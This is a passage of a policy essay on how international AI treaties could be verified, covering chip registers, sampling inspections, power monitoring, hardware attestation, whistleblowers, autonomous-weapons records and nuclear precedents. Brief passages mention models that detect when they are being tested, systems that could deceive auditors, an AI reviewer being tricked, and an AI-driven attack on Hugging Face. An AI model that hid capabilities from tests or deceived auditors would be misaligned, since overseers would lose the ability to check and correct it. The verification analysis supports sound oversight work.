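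Emergency shutdown needs cooperation across borders because copies of a model may run in several countries. The World Economic Forum article proposes automatic shutdown when monitoring detects a violation. This works for copies the developer controls, but if a stolen copy is running in a data centre in another country, only that country can order the data centre's owner to switch it off. A treaty could oblige members to act on each other's shutdown requests within hours, and to name an official who can receive them at any time. Governments would want some evidence first, since a rival could otherwise use false alarms to shut down their companies.

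An independent audit would check whether the other duties work in practice. An auditor could plant errors to see if the reviewers notice, or order a shutdown during normal operation and count the copies still running. An independent auditor must be able to choose what to examine, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not fully do. Auditors would probably do more than a cap on compute would against the errors seen so far, but they would be of little use against a system that could deceive them.

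Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should not wait for a treaty. According to cash.ch, he responded to the leaders' call by saying that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. His criticism applies more to the halt, which needs nearly every country to take part, than to the duties to test and report. A few governments could impose those duties at home first and share the results later.

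## How compliance could be verified

Governments that test models in their own countries and share the results still have to convince one another that the results are true. Premise 5 depends on whether they can. The penalties in the race game do too, because they deter cheating only if someone is likely to notice it.

### Testing a system and verifying a state

Verification means checking whether a state or company keeps an agreed rule, which takes more than testing whether a system behaves as required. Suppose a treaty forbids companies from running models that can break into computer networks on their own, and a company gives inspectors a model that fails every hacking task they set. The result may be accurate, but the company could be running a different version for its own staff or training a stronger model in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and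 colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, points out that even perfect tests are no help against a model that inspectors don't know exists.

A foreign inspector who tested only OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI itself missed a version of that model in its first shutdown, so even an honest declaration can be incomplete.

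A rule can also fail even when compliance is verified. Inspectors might establish that nobody in a country trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, but a model below that limit could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a good technical rule as a separate problem, which is also unsolved.

For rules on large data centres, they divide verification into four claims that inspectors have to check:

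- what a company declares about its use of chips is true;
- the declared use obeys the rule;
- the known data centres do nothing else on a large scale;
- there are no large hidden data centres.

"Large" here means thousands of chips running for months. Testing a model only helps inspectors check that a declared use obeys the rule, and a government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the government will build the hidden data centre, and the whole scheme will have a 30 per cent chance of catching it.

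### Where the chips are

Chips are easier to track than code or data. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. States could keep a register of each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors could visit a random sample to check whether the chips are where the register lists them.

Chips sold before the register begins are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to look for them using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and tips from insiders. These searches would probably miss some chips, especially smuggled ones.

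The random visits are cheap at first sight. Suppose a government has diverted 1 per cent of a large registered stock to a secret site. One random check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a chip that is in its place, so n checks all miss the diversion with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need

n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 229

or about 230 checks. The number is practically the same whether the stock is 100,000 chips or 10 million.

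But 1 per cent of 10 million is 100,000 chips, enough to fill an enormous data centre. A government could divert only 10,000, or 0.1 per cent of the stock, and 230 checks would then find a gap only about one time in five. Inspectors would need around 2,300 checks to restore a 90 per cent chance of finding one. They should therefore first decide how many chips would be dangerous in a secret site, then set the sample size accordingly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar when it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size.

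Sampling from the register cannot detect chips that were never registered. A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. If clerks have recorded the wrong location for one chip in 200, then 230 checks have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one such error, even in a country that has diverted nothing. A single missing chip should therefore lead to questions rather than accusations. If chips really are missing, inspectors still have to find out where they went. The method needs no new technology, but it needs a register that rival governments accept and inspectors who can arrive before anyone moves chips between sites.

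To find a hidden site, inspectors can look for its size and its use of power. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site uses 42 megawatts for more than three months, about as much as 35,000 American homes. It needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, and satellites may detect the building work and the waste heat. A gigawatt data centre is more than 20 times as large. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of one takes 12 months, so analysts would have many chances to see it being built.

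Satellite images and electricity bills can reveal a data centre, but they don't show what it is for. Analysts looking for unexplained power use would also raise false alarms over factories and cryptocurrency mines. A government could hide AI chips underground, or spread them over 30 sites of 1,000 chips, with each site using no more power than a factory. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes as a precaution that doing so will soon put them at little disadvantage.

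A 96-day run could also fall entirely between annual inspections, ending almost nine months before the next visit. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model would take 32 days to train a year later and 11 days the year after that. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, takes 23 hours on the same chips.

### What the chips compute

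Inspectors at a known data centre have to find out what it computes, but no company will let them take copies of its models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a check that is reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. Most of the difficulty is in learning one fact about a computation without learning the rest.

Under the usual proposal, a company declares which code and data it used to train a model, and it saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick some of the stretches between saved copies at random and repeat them on chips they trust. If they start from one copy and end up close to the next, that part of the declaration is probably true. If the company has invented one stretch in 20, then 45 random checks have a 90 per cent chance of including an invented one.

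Inspectors must set a tolerance for what counts as "close", because chips do not always give exactly the same result twice. Too strict a tolerance will lead them to accuse honest companies, while too loose a one may let a cheat forge a record of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues list further tests that could expose such forgeries, but researchers have not finished developing them.

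Repeating a company's declared work cannot reveal other work done on the same chips, but inspectors could look for it by measuring the chips' power use with sensors and checking whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Inefficient software could make an honest company look suspicious, so inspectors would have to allow a margin of error, which a dishonest company could use for secret work. Suppose inspectors cannot account for 10 per cent of the computing at a site with 100,000 chips. A secret project could then use the equivalent of 10,000 chips, which would take 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations but less than three days to perform 10²⁴. Power sensors would therefore be much better at enforcing a high limit on operations than a low one.

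Devices on the network could add to this by recording a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install equipment outside the chips within several months of focused effort. That seems optimistic if the equipment must be precise, because Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins of error may require a sensor or network device for every chip, or millions in total. The best network devices would also require newly designed hardware next to the chips. Network devices are useless if the company encrypts the data and keeps the key.

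The most exact evidence would come from the chips. A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate stating which code and data it used, so inspectors would not have to infer this from outside. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on each other's secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests.

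However, a pilot between parties who want it to work is an easy test. Under a treaty, the chips would be in buildings belonging to the inspected government, and its engineers could take them apart. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate, and a government would have far more resources. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Harack and colleagues expect that new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

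One proposal is for two rival governments to build and jointly guard a neutral data centre, where they could check whether each other's AI companies comply with a treaty without seeing the companies' code or data. While a company trains a model, equipment at its site would calculate short strings, called hashes, from the training code and data. The hashes would not reveal what the files contain, but they would no longer match if anyone changed the files. The company would later bring the files to the neutral data centre, where a program would confirm that they match the hashes, check whether they comply with the treaty and release only the result. Inspectors would still have to examine and monitor the company's site, because the company could train a second model on equipment that produces no hashes.

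None of this is ready for a treaty between rivals. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a verification scheme, and Baker and colleagues were still asking for them a year later. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, again argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets. That may prove right, but somebody must first build the tools and try to defeat them. Until then, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors permanent physical access to the chips and start with the coarser question of whether a site is training new models or only running existing ones.

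### What a model can do and what researchers are working on

If a treaty limits compute and research, testing a model can sometimes provide evidence that a state may have broken those limits, because the model may be suddenly much better than they should allow. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes such tests among 28 ways to check a research ban, but says they can only show that further investigation is needed. Nobody can reliably predict how good a model will be from what went into it, so a surprisingly high score may have a legal explanation. A poor score is even weaker evidence, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

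Research is harder to monitor than training because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would perform that many operations in under four days. They would fit in one cabinet, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

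A secret team would still need big clusters to test its ideas, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Big clusters are easier to find. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code for all training on monitored chips and look for methods nobody has published or declared. A government could then discover a better method in secret but would have trouble using it in any large data centre that inspectors know about.

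An AI system could do the review and report only violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. But someone would have to make sure the review took place every time and nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Inspectors could also work permanently at the leading companies, as US regulators have done at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Either method would probably miss some violations and flag some permitted research, because permitted work on making models safer or cheaper can look very much like forbidden work on making them more capable.

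Scher estimates that the people who can advance the best AI models number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor closely. Monitoring them will help less as AI systems do more of the research, because copying a model is much easier than recruiting a scientist. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and a government that already watches its scientists would welcome an international duty to do so.

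### Whistleblowers and interviews

People working on a secret project may reveal it. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be only 18 per cent, so a government with something to hide would choose a small team and vet it carefully. The chances are also not independent in practice, because one arrest can frighten everyone else into silence.

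Money and protection can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not simply cut off contact.

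Inspectors could also interview staff, as they may under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and compare their accounts. Some people lie well, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to identify them. An angry employee may also make a false report, and an honest one may misunderstand a colleague's project. Still, states could use whistleblowers and interviews sooner than other methods, and together with ordinary espionage these are the best available ways to find hidden sites. Whistleblowing and interviews would probably work better in a country where people can criticise the government, so a treaty that relied on them alone might reveal more about American violations than about Chinese ones.

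### Human control of weapons

A weapons inspector usually has to find out whether a person controlled an action, and the weapon itself may contain no evidence of this. Some drones that wait for an operator's approval could already attack without it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for a group of scientists who want such weapons banned, observes that removing the operator could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. The drone would look the same afterwards, and an inspector who had read its code could not know what software the army would install later.

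Armies are unlikely to let foreigners read their weapons' code, and even if they did, a programmer can make a function very hard to find. Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years of work. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be comparatively easy to check, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew, but armies now depend too heavily on drones to give them up.

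Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, replies that inspectors should look for proof of human control over each attack instead of trying to prove that a weapon cannot act alone. The 2013 proposal works like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. It also records codes from physical keys that the operator and the commander must each use.
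2. A sealed device at the console calculates a short code from this record, called a hash, and adds the time. If anyone later changes a single bit of the record, the hash will no longer match.
3. The state keeps the record. Inspectors collect only the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about the attack.
4. A second device on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the hash from the console, which links the shot to an earlier command.
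5. After a suspicious attack, inspectors ask for the record, calculate its hash again and compare.

Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know how it works. The scheme uses standard technology, such as hashes and time stamps, and lets a state keep its military secrets unless it has to account for a particular attack. Gubrud also suggests checking some records at random, so that inspectors would not depend entirely on someone noticing a suspicious attack.

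The drone that hit the Ukrainian petrol station in July 2026 had no link to an operator, so if Russia had belonged to such a treaty and fitted the devices, it could not have produced a command from the moment of the attack. The scheme assumes the rule requires a person to decide on every attack, but the ICRC would let some weapons pick out tanks or warships within set limits. To check compliance with the ICRC's rule, the console would have to seal the type of target, the area and the time limit before launch, and the weapon would have to record where it went and what it attacked.

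A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the device sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army that fed the console a staged video would still get a valid hash. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult, since a soldier could lend someone a key. The record might show that an operator spent two seconds on a decision, which would be useful evidence of careless approval, but it could not show what she understood.

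Missing records are also a problem. An army could keep some drones without the devices and deny owning them. An army that obeyed the rule could lose a device to enemy fire or jamming and be unable to prove its compliance. Gubrud and Altmann expected that autonomous weapons would need large test programmes that would be hard to hide. This may still be true of a robotic warship, but it is much less reassuring about cheap drones, because an army at war can test them on the enemy.

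### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Supporters of AI verification often refer to the Cold War. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an advocacy post, cites nuclear agreements as a precedent for rivals who want to slow down without naively trusting each other. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the IAEA's tools for lessons that AI inspectors could use.

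The best parallel is between nuclear material and chips. Both are physical, expensive and hard to make, so inspectors can count, seal and film them. Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it was used last month to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather. A stolen model, unlike stolen plutonium, can also be copied any number of times.

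Hidden sites have also been the main weakness of nuclear inspections. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, states drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country chooses whether to join. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own work. An AI agency would probably depend on intelligence agencies too, and would have to judge evidence from governments with their own interests.

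The chemical industry, like AI, is dual-use, since the same factory can make a pesticide or a weapon. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand in return. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stocks, which were destroyed, but international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017.

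Some precedents are more encouraging. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. From the 1970s onwards, the two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, and an AI treaty could include a similar promise not to conceal data centres. Some rules have held without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly refrain from using. But an army might lose much more by giving up autonomous drones than it does by giving up blinding lasers.

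Governments' willingness to accept inspectors has also depended on fear. Finke points out that governments opened their nuclear plants to the IAEA because they believed nuclear war was a real danger, and President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. Few governments talk about AI as that kind of danger yet, and unless they believe it is, they will find reasons to refuse intrusive inspections even when the verification technology works.

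### Whether AI rules are unverifiable

Rules on the largest AI training runs can be verified because these runs still need buildings, power plants, tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of staff. Sceptics say that nobody can verify rules on AI because software is invisible and easy to copy, and they are right about a drone's software, a small experiment or a model that someone has already downloaded. Verification can miss some violations and still work, provided that dangerous ones are likely enough to come to light in time for other governments to respond.

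Several mediocre methods can together make detection likely. If three independent methods each have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a hidden data centre, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will detect it. A government's efforts to avoid one method can also expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites would miss it, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal the project.

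False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the three methods wrongly flags an honest country in 5 per cent of years, 20 honest countries will face about three false alarms a year between them. A treaty that treated every alarm as a violation would soon collapse. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating more closely, and demanding a temporary shutdown of the data centre only if doubts remain. A government could use these steps to stall, so each would need a short deadline.

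The optimism about technical methods deserves some caution. It comes largely from a small group of researchers, some of whom worked on more than one of these studies, and RAND published its paper before peer review. Baker and colleagues also expect violations to become easier as chips improve and training takes less compute. They see verification as a way to learn about the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, and don't think it can hold back a given ability forever.

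Current methods could verify compliance with rules that concern large, visible things or that need only modest certainty. States could register big data centres and new chips, and let inspectors visit a sample. They could also station inspectors at leading companies, watch shutdown drills and protect employees who report concealed incidents. Harack and colleagues think joint projects can also be verified today, because the partners can see how the money and chips they contribute are used. These methods would probably reveal a very large secret data centre, though perhaps not in time.

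Rivals need new technology to check a limit on training compute without seeing each other's models, and the lower the limit, the more precise the technology has to be. New technology is also needed to check a rule that companies may run only models that have passed a safety test, because inspectors must be able to confirm that the model in the data centre is the one they tested. The duty to publish error rates for different groups is similarly hard to verify, because a company could publish excellent figures for one version and use another on job applicants. Sealed records for weapons are less demanding technically, but armies would have to agree to fit recording devices to a great many cheap drones.

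Other rules rest mainly on trust. Nobody can now verify a ban on small-scale research, or a ban on self-replication once a capable model is free to download. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons also rests mainly on trust, because no nuclear power will open its command system to a rival's inspectors. As in the race game, governments can still keep such a promise if each believes that breaking it would endanger its own country.
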